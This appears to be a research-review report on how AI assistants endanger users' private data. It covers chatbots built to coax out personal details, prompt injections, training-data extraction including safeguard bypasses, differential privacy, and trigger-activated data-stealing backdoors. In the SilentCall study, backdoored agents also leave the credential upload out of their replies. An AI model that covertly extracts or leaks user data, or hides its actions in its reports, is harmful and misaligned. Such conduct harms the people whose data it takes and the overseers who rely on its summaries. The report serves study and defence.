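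A builder's instructions already have the operator's authority, unlike an outsider's injection, so a filter that looks for commands in emails or web pages won't detect them. Testing the model won't help either, because the builder doesn't have to change it. But a hijacked assistant may already have access to the victim's mailbox, while the deposit adviser starts with only what people choose to tell it, so its builder has to attract users and then persuade them to share information.

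### A randomised trial

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would reveal personal information to chatbots built to draw it out. They recruited 600 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept 502 after removing those who failed attention checks, hardly used the chatbot or gave the same answer throughout the questionnaire. Each person was randomly assigned to one of 12 chatbots, which combined four system prompts with three freely available models. Participants learned the study's full purpose only afterwards.

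The ordinary version had default instructions. The direct version openly asked for personal information, and the user-benefit version answered the user's question before asking. The reciprocal version also answered first, but added sympathy, short stories about other people's experiences and assurances of confidentiality. The models refused a plain instruction to collect personal data until the researchers reworded it.

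A program then counted the items of personal information in each conversation, using 103 categories. Its results closely matched a researcher's on a sample of 60 conversations.

| Version | Personal information obtained | Perceived privacy risk | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Least, usually close to none | Lower than direct and user-benefit | Higher than direct and user-benefit |
| Direct | Most, level with user-benefit | Higher than ordinary and reciprocal | Lower than ordinary and reciprocal |
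| User-benefit | Most, level with direct | Higher than ordinary and reciprocal | Lower than ordinary |
| Reciprocal | More than ordinary, less than the other two | Lower than direct and user-benefit | No significant difference from ordinary |

The paper shows the amounts in a chart but doesn't state averages. King's College London's press release about the trial, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), puts the largest increase at 12.5 times.

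Much of that increase probably came simply from asking. In 84.9% of its conversations, the ordinary version seldom asked for personal information, whereas the other three versions asked regularly. The direct version obtained as much as the user-benefit version without using any particular method of persuasion.

Sympathy had more effect on how people felt and whether they told the truth. Participants expressed discomfort in 33.6% of conversations with the direct version and 19% with the user-benefit version. One said it "felt like I was being interrogated". Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal version. The researchers also compared some participants' answers with their Prolific records and confirmed that 40 had given false details. Of these, 33 had used the direct or user-benefit version, four the reciprocal version and three the ordinary one. Both the paper and the press release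 call the reciprocal strategy the most effective, but this is true only for a builder who values honest answers and low suspicion over the quantity of data.

The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, obtained more information than the two smaller ones. Participants noticed that it asked for too much, but they didn't rate it as riskier or less trustworthy. One of the smaller models tended to stop asking after the first few exchanges, which probably explains why it collected the least.

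In a separate test, Zhan and colleagues gave 50 new people an optional form that promised a more personal chatbot in return for their details. Only 24% filled in any of it, whereas 97.5% and 93% of participants disclosed something to the two chatbots that had obtained the most. Those participants answered 84% and 88% of the chatbots' personal questions. The comparison favours the chatbots, because the researchers picked the two most successful and because the form came before the user had received any help. Participants also gave the chatbots much fuller answers. One who wanted honeymoon advice described how the couple met and a parent's opposition to the marriage, while the longest free-text answer on the form was a sentence about family and reading.

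### What a paid sample can show

Because the researchers assigned people at random, the differences between versions are very likely due to the versions. The size of those differences outside the study is less certain. Every participant had completed at least 500 tasks on Prolific, so they were used to answering researchers' questions, and they may have trusted a chatbot more because it belonged to a study. A tenant in a real dispute might reveal more because the advice matters, or less because the website is unfamiliar. Each participant also had only one conversation, so the trial could not measure trust that builds over months.

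People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, and less often shared health and income information. The chatbots had no access to anyone's accounts, so the trial doesn't show how many people would choose such an assistant, connect a mailbox to it or give it a password. Participants said they would be about as willing to tell ChatGPT the same things, but such statements are weaker evidence than observed behavior.

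### Getting one particular fact

An attacker may want a particular kind of information, such as financial details. In *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots targets of this kind and tested them on 84 people in China, mostly students, who each had nine conversations. The most successful version estimated how willing and able the user was to disclose information and changed its approach accordingly.

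One participant wanted help managing time before exams. The chatbot gave sensible advice, then obtained the participant's phone number by offering to set up personal reminders, a service that did not exist. Another participant refused to give a work password because company policy forbade it, and the chatbot dropped the subject and kept helping. This is only one case, but it suggests that following a rule set in advance may protect people better than judging each request as it comes.

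The chatbots that used persuasion obtained the kind of information they sought in 61.7% of conversations. The paper gives the rate without persuasion as 20.2% in one place and 32.7% in another, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The chatbot without persuasion also tried to collect information, and the study had no ordinary chatbot for comparison. The researchers did not check whether the answers were true. The result is clearer for information that people use to prove their identity, which participants never revealed when the chatbot had no specific target but revealed in 43.7% of conversations where it was the target. In these targeted conversations, people rated the most successful version no less trustworthy than the one without persuasion.

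### Honest assistants made to ask

An outsider may be able to make somebody else's assistant ask users for private details. In *VortexPIA*, Cui, Pan and colleagues (2025) planted text in the material that six models received along with maths and cryptography questions. The text misled the models about what the user had already shared, and in response they asked for private details.

The paper reports an "attack success rate" of 90.9% for Qwen2.5-72B. This rate is an average score, not the share of attempts that succeeded. Two language models, one of them Qwen2.5-72B itself, scored each reply from 0 to 1 based on how many private questions it contained, how sensitive they were and how likely a user was to answer. The two models' scores could differ widely. In a test on a research tool called DeepSearch, one model's scores averaged 65.75% and the other's 97.75%. These figures therefore can't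 be used to estimate how often the attack would obtain users' data.

A more solid measurement shows that an injection can make an honest assistant ask for personal data. When the planted text listed 13 kinds of data, including a home address and a bank card PIN, two of the models asked for an average of 87.2% of them. A language model counted these requests, and people checked the results.

No users took part in the study, so nobody knows how many would have answered the assistant's questions. Someone who wants help with algebra may well become suspicious if the assistant asks for a PIN. Any answer would also go to the assistant's honest operator, not to the attacker. Cui and colleagues suggest that the operator might later train a model on the conversation and that the attacker could then extract the data from it, but they did not test those steps. An attacker could get the data sooner by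 combining the questions with one of the exfiltration methods described earlier, as Greshake and colleagues did with Bing Chat.

The six models' system prompts already included an instruction not to request private information, but this evidently did not prevent the attack. A detector did little better. Its average confidence that a prompt contained an injection was 44.9% for this attack, compared with 99.4% for a crude conventional one.

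### Review before and after publication

An app store could refuse to publish an assistant like the deposit adviser, but OpenAI's ban on collecting passwords, API keys and other credentials through Actions did not keep out GPTs that did so. Wu and colleagues collected about 119,500 GPTs in May 2024, when OpenAI said it might not review them. Only 4.6% had Actions, and 9.1% of those had an Action that collected credentials. That is roughly 500 GPTs, or about 0.4% of the total. Many of their builders may have been careless rather than dishonest, since API keys were the most common item and some Actions used credentials to manage other services for the user. Only 0.7% of the GPTs with Actions collected passwords.

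*GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) reports that a search for "girlfriend" brought up romantic chatbots that OpenAI had banned, and notes that builders can replace forbidden words with synonyms. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, summarises the GPTracker project, whose researchers collected more than 750,000 GPTs over eight months and found thousands that broke OpenAI's rules, including some that sent users to phishing sites. That count covers many kinds of violation and does not show how many GPTs covertly question their users.

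OpenAI reviews the apps in its newer ChatGPT store, which grew from 122 apps in December 2025 to 888 by May 2026. Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) point out in *Confused ChatGPT* that checks made before publication are limited, because developers run these apps on their own servers and some apps compose their messages to ChatGPT only while someone is using them. A reviewer cannot tell from the published code what those messages will contain.

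Wang and colleagues also found that a malicious app could influence how ChatGPT used other apps in the same conversation. They showed the app altering requests and causing unauthorised actions, but did not show it stealing data. They reported the problem to OpenAI, which had not fixed it when they published in June 2026.

### Disclosure, approval and limits on questions

Each Action must have a privacy policy. Wu and colleagues used a language model to compare these policies with the data requested in the Actions' specifications. Only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed all of this data, although nearly half clearly disclosed more than half of it. Users of one recipe assistant, for example, might have expected it to process their ingredients and dietary preferences, but it also contained an advertising Action that received their entire question, including any health details. Companies other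 than the GPT's builder developed most Actions, so the builder may not know everything they collect. A builder who intends to steal data can also write a false policy.

GPTs ask for the user's consent before they contact an outside service. According to *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025), users usually do not know what the request is for or which data it will share. Check Point described a clearer dialog, which a customised assistant could bypass with hidden name lookups until OpenAI fixed the flaw. Even a clear dialog may not help the tenant, who is likely to approve the request because they have already decided that the adviser needs to know their income. None of these studies measured whether approval prompts reduce how much data people give away.

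Zhang and colleagues propose a warning when an assistant repeatedly asks for sensitive information unrelated to the user's task. Zhan and colleagues suggest similar alerts, along with software that detects personal details before the user sends them. Neither team tested its proposal. In the trial, participants found the reciprocal chatbot's questions about as relevant and justified as the ordinary one's, so a warning based on relevance could miss the reciprocal version, which people trusted most.

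A fixed ban on assistants asking for certain information would be easier to apply, since a deposit adviser, for example, never needs a password. The platform would have to enforce it outside the system prompt, because the builder controls that prompt. The ban could not cover income or home addresses without also hampering honest advisers, and it would not apply to assistants that builders run on their own websites.

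## What training on conversations leaves in the model

A tenant who describes a rent dispute to an honest assistant may also be supplying training text for a future model. If the developer trains on the conversation, some of it may remain in the model's weights, and Cui and colleagues suggested that an attacker could try to extract it. To succeed, the attacker needs the model to have retained the relevant words and must find a prompt that makes the model output them.

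### Which assistants train on consumer chats

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined 28 policies and help pages from six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, while typically excluding business customers' data. The evidence was weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention training on chats, so the researchers relied on a notice in the chat window.

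Microsoft has since changed its position. The account below draws on the 2026 versions of OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* and similar pages from Microsoft and Meta, as well as a May 2025 page from xAI.

| Assistant | Does the developer train on consumer chats? | How a user can prevent it |
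|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, by default | Change the setting or use a temporary chat |
| Gemini | Yes, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Change the setting or use a temporary chat |
| Claude | Yes, if the user's setting allows it | Change the setting or use an incognito chat |
| Meta AI | Yes | King and colleagues found no clear way in 2025 |
| Grok | Yes, unless the user opts out | Change the setting or use a private chat |
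| Copilot, older app | Yes, unless the user opts out | Change the setting |
| Copilot, app released in August 2026 | No, not for its foundation models | No action needed |

Sources differ on whether Anthropic trains Claude on users' chats by default. Anthropic says it trains on chats if users choose to allow it, and existing users had to make that choice by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reads the new terms as permitting training unless the user disables it, whereas the old terms required the user to enable it. King and colleagues also classify Claude as trained on chats by default.

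Opting out of training has exceptions. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out rates a reply, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. Google may likewise use feedback, along with up to 24 hours of earlier chats, and users cannot change a setting to stop it from turning chats into anonymised data for improving its services. Google also keeps chats that its human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes their own copy.

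For someone who has connected a mailbox, how a company uses data from connected accounts may matter more than how it uses typed questions. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive from training, but not text that the user copies into the chat. Google uses information from connected apps to provide and improve Gemini. In March 2026, Meta updated *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) to clarify that it may train on messages people choose to share with its AI features.

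Anthropic says that if a user turns off the training setting, it will leave their stored chats out of future training runs, but the data will remain in runs already under way and in finished models. If the user allows training, Anthropic keeps chats for five years, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, so one conversation could be used to train several generations of models.

These policies mostly set out what a company may do, and don't specify how many chats were used to train a particular model or at what stage.

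### What counts as memorisation

The usual definition concerns exact copying. Write p‖s for a passage p followed immediately by a string s, and f(p) for the text that a model produces after p when it always picks the most likely next token. The string s is extractable given k tokens of preceding text if some passage p of k tokens satisfies both

p‖s occurs in the training data, and f(p) = s.

In the standard test, researchers prompt the model with 50 tokens of known training text (about 38 English words) and check whether it produces the next 50 word for word (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, *Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) points out that a passage is easier to extract if a shorter prompt is enough. It also warns that a model may show no memorization on this exact-match test and still reproduce a passage with a word or two changed.

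A message can be extractable in a developer's test and still be very hard for a stranger to find. Suppose a tenant once typed a long message that ended with a bank account number. The developer has the message, so they can run the standard test, which prompts the model with the first half and checks whether it produces the rest. A stranger doesn't have the first half to use as a prompt. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) therefore studies what an attacker can extract efficiently without prior knowledge of the training data.

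Membership inference is a narrower attack, in which the attacker already has a piece of text and wants to know whether the developer trained the model on it. The attacker often checks whether the model predicts the text better than would be expected if it hadn't been trained on it. This recovers no new text, but it can still reveal something about the person who wrote it. If a developer trained a model only on chats from a debt advice service, an attacker who establishes that a tenant's message was among them learns that the tenant sought debt advice.

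Membership inference can also help with extraction. An attacker can have a model generate thousands of passages, most of them invented, and then use membership inference to pick out the ones most likely to come from the training data. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) studies this combination on GPT-Neo, a freely available model with 1.3 billion parameters.

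A correct answer does not always come from memory. If a prompt contains a person's name and employer, a model may produce the right email address just by following the usual pattern. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites researchers who argue that such cues have inflated estimates of memorisation. One way to separate memory from guesswork, set out in *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025), is to compare models trained with a passage x and models trained without it:

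mem(x) = (average score on x with x in training) − (average score on x without it).

If both groups of models get the email address right equally often, mem(x) is zero and the address was a guess. This comparison requires training many models, so most studies of large models use the copying test instead.

### Repetition, size and length

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) found that the share of text a model reproduces rises with how often the text occurs in the training data, the size of the model and the number of tokens in the prompt. Each relationship was roughly log-linear, so each tenfold increase in one of these factors adds about as many percentage points as the previous tenfold increase in that factor.

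Repetition makes a passage more likely to be memorized because training adjusts the weights slightly towards the passage each time the model processes it. A passage that occurs a thousand times gets a thousand such adjustments, and a larger model has more capacity to retain the result. A longer prompt makes memorized text easier to extract, though it doesn't change what the weights contain. Many letters could begin with "I am writing about my deposit", but fifty exact tokens from one letter may fit only that letter.

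The length of the passage the attacker wants also matters. If a model gives each correct next token a probability q, and generates by sampling, it produces n correct tokens in a row with probability

q^n.

If the model has a probability q = 0.99 of producing each token correctly given the ones before it, it has about a 61% chance of reproducing 50 tokens exactly and a 0.7% chance of reproducing 500. A long conversation is much harder to recover exactly than a phone number inside it, if the model retained both equally well.

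Most private messages occur only once in a training set, so a model is less likely to memorize them than a famous speech that appears many times. But some people paste the same signature, address or company details into dozens of chats, and training on all of those chats exposes the model to the details repeatedly. Someone who tampers with a model can also make it memorize more of its training data than it would in ordinary training.

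### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

The best-known early demonstration used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) generated a large amount of text from the model and used membership inference to choose 1,800 passages that seemed likely to be memorised. They checked these against the training data with limited help from OpenAI and found that 604 were memorised. Some contained people's names, phone numbers and addresses. Several of the memorised passages each appeared in only one document, although that document might repeat the passage many times.

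Unlike GPT-2, which only continued text, ChatGPT had been trained further to hold conversations. Nasr and colleagues found that an attacker could use existing methods to extract gigabytes of training data from freely available models. ChatGPT resisted those methods, so they developed an attack that made it stop behaving like a chatbot and emit training data at 150 times its normal rate. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200 in fees.

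The researchers did not have OpenAI's training data, so they searched a large collection of web text for the output and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. A match that long is extremely unlikely to be a coincidence. They told OpenAI about the attack and waited 90 days before publishing. Ahmed and colleagues say that earlier versions of ChatGPT were vulnerable.

The new attack showed that an assistant can seem to reveal little of its training data and still have the text in its weights. This was true of ChatGPT, whose training as a chatbot had made the text harder to extract without removing it.

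### Whole books from commercial models

In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models. They gave each model a short piece of a book's opening, usually a sentence or two, and then repeatedly asked it to continue. They supplied no more of the book. To avoid counting chance resemblances, they counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order. If those passages total m words and the book has B words, the share recovered is

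m / B.

For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the shares in their best runs were:

| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

Gemini and Grok continued the book when asked, while the other two models did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Each model ran with different settings, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by risk. They are also the method's best results. Most experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book, though Claude produced nearly all of four books, two of them still in copyright.

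The researchers notified all four companies on 9 September 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its app, but Ahmed and colleagues do not say that their report was the reason. When the 90-day waiting period ended on 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems.

Newer models have since replaced all four, so the percentages may not apply to today's assistants. The experiment shows that commercial models could memorize very long passages and that safeguards did not reliably stop them from reproducing those passages. But a bestseller is easier to extract than the tenant's message about the bank account, because many copies and quotations of the book circulate online and anyone can look up its first sentence.

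### Private messages

The closest evidence about personal correspondence comes from the emails of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. US regulators later published a large collection of its employees' emails, which became part of a public training set. The model's developers obtained these privately written messages as public data.

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) used that collection to test GPT-J, a freely available model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers prompted it 5,000 times without including any text from the emails. On average over three runs, the replies contained 374 different addresses that appear in the Enron data. The researchers had to check the replies against the data because a model asked for an email address will almost always produce something that looks like one. An attacker who tried this on a commercial assistant would get a mixture of real and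 invented addresses and would need another way to tell them apart.

*Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) examines models trained on conversations, specifically bots that handle tasks such as finding a restaurant. During a conversation, the bot keeps a structured summary of what the customer wants, for example an expensive restaurant in the north of the town. The attacker tries to recover these summaries from the model without access to the conversations behind them. In the easier version, the attacker already knows part of a summary and tries to recover the rest. The summaries are short and follow a fixed format, so recovering one does not show that an attacker could recover a person's free conversation with ChatGPT.

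A limited search found no published case in which someone recovered another user's private chat from the weights of a commercial assistant. This is only weak evidence that it can't be done, because successful extraction would be hard to confirm. Nasr and colleagues could confirm their results because the web text was public, but only the developer has the chats. An outsider who obtained a real chat usually couldn't prove it was real, though the person who wrote it might recognise it if they saw it.

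A researcher could get around this by typing an invented secret into their own account, allowing the developer to train on the chat, and looking for the secret in later models. Finding it would show that a model had memorized text from a user's chat. A failed search would be much less informative, because the developer might have left that chat out of the training data, or the model might retain only text that occurs more often.

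### Removing duplicates and personal details

Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data, so developers can reduce memorisation by deleting duplicates before training. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found that models trained on deduplicated data emitted memorised text about ten times less often, with no loss of accuracy. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that, on average, models generated a sequence that occurred ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as one that occurred once.

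Removing duplicates leaves one copy of everything, including the tenant's message. It can also miss near-copies. If someone gives their address in twenty differently worded chats, no two chats are duplicates, but the address still occurs twenty times.

Developers can also remove personal details from chats before training. Of the six developers King and colleagues studied, only Microsoft described removing specific identifiers, including names, phone numbers and addresses. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training datasets. Meta says it may de-identify some data and remove duplicates, and acknowledges that training data may include names and other details people give its AI. None of these descriptions includes an error rate, so users cannot tell how many details remain.

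Software can find an email address by its form, but much of what identifies a person has no fixed form. A user might write that they are the only dentist in a named village and are leaving their husband. The message contains no personal name or number, but neighbours would know who wrote it. King and colleagues note that a conversation about health may reveal how someone caught a disease as well as that they have it. A filter strict enough to remove all such context would also remove much of what makes conversations useful for training.

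### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the result of training, whatever the record contains. Let D be a set of training data that includes the tenant's record, and D′ the same set without it. M is the training procedure, which involves random choices, and S is any set of possible results, such as all the finished models that would reveal the tenant's account number. The procedure is differentially private if

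Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every choice of S and every such pair of datasets, and also when D and D′ change places. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection.

Suppose that, without the tenant's record, training has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a model that reveals the number, perhaps through a lucky guess. At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.718. Including the record can then raise the chance to at most about 2.7 in 1,000, plus δ. The limit loosens quickly as ε grows:

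| ε | e^ε | Highest possible chance, before adding δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 148 | 148 in 1,000 |
| 8 | 2,981 | No limit, because the formula gives a figure above 100% |

A large ε may still protect a secret that is hard to guess. If an attacker would have a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing the secret from a model trained without the record, then including the record at ε = 8 raises that chance to at most about three in a million, plus δ.

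The term δ allows for rare failures. A procedure that picked one of n records at random and published it in full could satisfy the formula with a δ of about 1/n, so developers choose a δ far below that.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If each chat is a separate record and the tenant mentions the account number in five of them, the limit for all five uses 5ε instead of ε. At ε = 1, the 1 in 1,000 chance could then rise to 148 in 1,000, plus a larger allowance for δ. The developer can avoid this by treating everything from one person as a single record, but must then know which chats belong to the same person and limit their combined influence.

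In the usual method, the software calculates how each record would change the weights and shrinks any change above a fixed size. It sums the changes for a large batch of records, then adds random noise before updating the model. The noise hides whether any one record was present. The model can still learn patterns that thousands of records share, such as how people write about deposits, without learning one tenant's account number.

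The procedure treats a fact that occurs in only one record the same way whether it is a bank account number or a useful piece of history, so the model will struggle to learn either. The noise also slows the learning of common patterns, which developers offset with larger batches and more computing.

### VaultGemma

Google has used differential privacy to train the small models that predict words on its Gboard phone keyboard, which learn from what people type. Training a general language model entirely with differential privacy is much harder. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained this way, on the same mixture of data as its Gemma 2 models. When Google released it, it was the largest such model with freely available weights.

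VaultGemma has ε of at most 2 and δ of about 1 in 10 billion, where a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. In the example above, the 1 in 1,000 chance could then rise to at most about 7.4 in 1,000. Google ran the standard 50-token test and detected no memorisation. But the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. That gap comes from one small model, so it doesn't establish how much differential privacy would reduce a leading assistant's performance.

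A less demanding approach is to train on web text in the ordinary way, which teaches the model most of its language, and use differential privacy only for fine-tuning, the later stage that adapts the model to its job. The VaultGemma team warns that calling such a model private creates a false sense of security, because the original training data has no protection. The guarantee covers the tenant's chats if the developer uses them only in private fine-tuning, but it would not cover the tenant's address if that was on a web page in the original data. OpenAI and Meta do not mention differential privacy on the pages where they describe their training on chats.

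## Models trained to leak when a trigger appears

Private text can end up in a model's weights by accident, but someone who controls part of the training can also make a model leak on purpose. Suppose the letting agency wants to keep its tenants' data away from AI companies. It downloads a free model advertised for property management, runs it on its own computers, and connects it to the tenancy files and a web search tool. The model does the job well, but its publisher has also trained it to fetch tenants' details and send them out when a conversation contains a certain trigger.

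### How a backdoor gets into a model

The attacker in this example publishes a tampered fine-tune, a version of someone else's model that the attacker has trained further. An attacker can also poison data that an honest developer will train on, such as text from the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text that developers take from Wikipedia. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but researchers have studied this less.

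Soon after a developer releases a model, other people publish compressed copies that run on ordinary computers, and many users download one of those instead of the original. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever makes such a copy could add a backdoor to it and reach the widest audience. A copy could therefore contain a backdoor even if the original developer did nothing wrong.

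Training adjusts a model's weights towards the behaviour in each example. If most examples show normal behaviour and some pair a trigger with a harmful action, the model can learn to behave normally without the trigger and take the harmful action when it appears. A planted memory can also make a model's behaviour depend on a trigger.

Ordinary tests are bad at finding such a rule. If a share r of the test questions contains the trigger, the model's score is

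(1 − r) × s₀ + r × s₁,

where s₀ is its average score on ordinary questions and s₁ its average on triggered ones. For a tester who doesn't know the trigger, r will usually be zero, and the score will be s₀ whatever the model does when triggered. Pallakonda and colleagues ran 18 standard benchmarks on backdoored models. The versions with 8 billion parameters averaged within 0.6 percentage points of the original model. Four of the benchmarks measured safety, bias or accuracy, and these could not reliably separate the backdoored models from clean ones either.

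### Safety training and the amount of poison

*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), is the best-known study of whether later training removes a backdoor. They trained models to behave harmfully, for example by writing insecure code, when the prompt contained a cue such as a particular year. The behaviour survived standard safety training and, according to Souly and colleagues, was more likely to survive in larger models. A likely reason it survived is that training corrects only what a model does during that training, so it may miss a response that never appears there. The experiment did not involve data theft, and Matsuoka notes that it does not show how common such backdoors are in released models.

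Hubinger and colleagues added their backdoors after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Souly and colleagues asked how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to add to the pretraining data to create a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more text, as developers do. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but did not work with 100.

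Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data. If N documents contain t tokens each on average, and the whole training set has D tokens, that share is

Nt / D.

The 250 poisoned documents, of 1,680 tokens each, make up about 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's, roughly 20 times the share, and the attack worked about equally well on both. A developer therefore can't rely on a larger training set to dilute the poisoned documents, and a larger set also gives an attacker more places to plant them.

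The backdoor in these tests made a model produce gibberish, which is much simpler than finding a tenant's file and sending it to someone. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would remain after the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text. The number of poisoned examples needed can also differ from 250. In later tests of models that use tools, 100 were enough for one backdoor, while another never worked with fewer than 750.

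### Three routes to a data-stealing model

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested backdoors that made an assistant send a user's details or request to an outside server. In one simulated setting, the assistant handled customer service for a shop or an airline, and in the other it carried out tasks on websites.

| How the backdoor got in | Leak rate with trigger, customer service | Leak rate with trigger, websites |
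|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data | 97.1%, from 100 examples | 99.1%, from 454 examples |
| A backdoored model that the victim then fine-tuned on clean data | Over 90% | 100% |
| Hostile text in pages or tools used to collect training data | 100% | 91.7% |

Through the last route, an outsider who controls only a web page can change a model's weights. It exploits a common way of making training data, in which a developer has a large model attempt thousands of tasks, then trains a smaller one on records of its work. If the large model obeys a prompt injection on the outsider's page, the smaller model trains on a record of an assistant obeying it and learns to do the same.

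In this last case the trigger was the injected text itself, so Boisvert and colleagues checked how well it worked as an ordinary prompt injection. Before the poisoned training, it worked on the smaller models in 17% of the customer service tasks and 41% of the website tasks. The training therefore made the attack much more effective, although the attacker still has to get the deployed assistant to read the text.

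A developer who judged these models only by task performance would have been satisfied with them. One model completed 43.8% of the customer service tasks after training on the poisoned records, up from 22.6% before. Those records contained useful examples of the job as well as hostile text.

Further training didn't remove the backdoor. Besides the fine-tuning on clean data, Boisvert and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each task it completes. Over three rounds, task completion rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the leak rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The process did nothing to discourage the backdoor because the training tasks did not contain the trigger and the reward did not penalise leaks.

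### Back-Reveal and its assumptions

In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei presented Back-Reveal, a backdoor that fetches a user's stored data and sends it out disguised as a search. They installed it in three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters and tested each in three fields: livestreaming, dementia care and AI courses. When a question contained the trigger, the models read the stored data and then sent an outbound request in 94.3% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the model, field and length of trigger. When the trigger was two or three words long, they did this for at most 0.3% of 5,000 general questions that didn't contain it. The models' scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%.

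All the user profiles in the study were synthetic, and the tool calls ran in a sandbox. The attack also depends on three assumptions about the victim's system:

- the user has downloaded and installed the attacker's model;
- the model can read the stored data about the user through a tool;
- the model can send requests to servers of its own choosing.

The letting agency's system meets all three conditions if its search tool will contact any address. Someone who uses ChatGPT through OpenAI's website does not meet the first condition, and a limit on outbound requests would prevent the third from being met. Zhang and Pei accept that hosted services with strict limits are less exposed.

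They also tested two commercial-style filters and seven programs that rank search results. None prevented the theft, because all nine examine the text a search returns, whereas the stolen data leaves in the request. In principle, an attacker's server could also return text that leads the assistant to ask its user for more details. The paper estimates how much this would add over several turns, but it bases the estimate on separate success rates and assumes a cooperative user.

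### A reply that leaves out the theft

Pallakonda and colleagues built SilentCall, a backdoor in an assistant that writes and runs commands for software engineers. Once the date in its system prompt reaches a certain year, the assistant uploads the user's credentials while doing what the user asked. In tests with 1,000 triggered requests, every version did this at least 99.6% of the time. The upload address did not exist, so no data went anywhere.

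At normal settings, none of the assistant's replies mentioned the upload. When the researchers gave the original model a conversation in which the upload had already happened, over 90% of its replies mentioned it, so the omission was a result of the training. The replies in the poisoned training examples described only the legitimate work, and the models learned to leave out the upload without a separate reward for secrecy.

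Pallakonda and colleagues say that many people who run such assistants on their own machines check each tool call at first, then switch to automatic approval and read only the summary. The researchers did not measure how common this is, but anyone who works this way would see no sign of the theft.

### Models that capture a later developer's data

The letting agency might also fine-tune the downloaded model on its own correspondence with tenants. Someone who had already tampered with the model may then be able to recover that correspondence. The model needs no tools or access to the tenancy files for this, because fine-tuning puts the data into its weights.

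Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, exploited the way training changes a model. A single unit in a neural network computes w·x + b, where x is the list of numbers that represents the input, and w and b are weights. When one example activates the unit, a training step changes w by −ηgx and b by −ηg. Here η is the size of the step and g measures how the unit's output affects the model's error. Dividing the first change by the second gives

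(−ηgx) / (−ηg) = x,

which is the training example. In an ordinary model, thousands of later changes mix with this one and obscure it. Feng and Tramèr altered models so that certain units would record one example and then stop changing.

They recovered dozens of fine-tuning examples from an image classifier and from BERT, an older text model, and some of the recovered sentences were nearly perfect. But the main attack works only if the attacker obtains the fine-tuned weights, for instance because the victim publishes them, and if the victim retrained the whole model, not just a small add-on. The tampering also reduced accuracy and sometimes ruined the model altogether. The published results exclude those failed runs.

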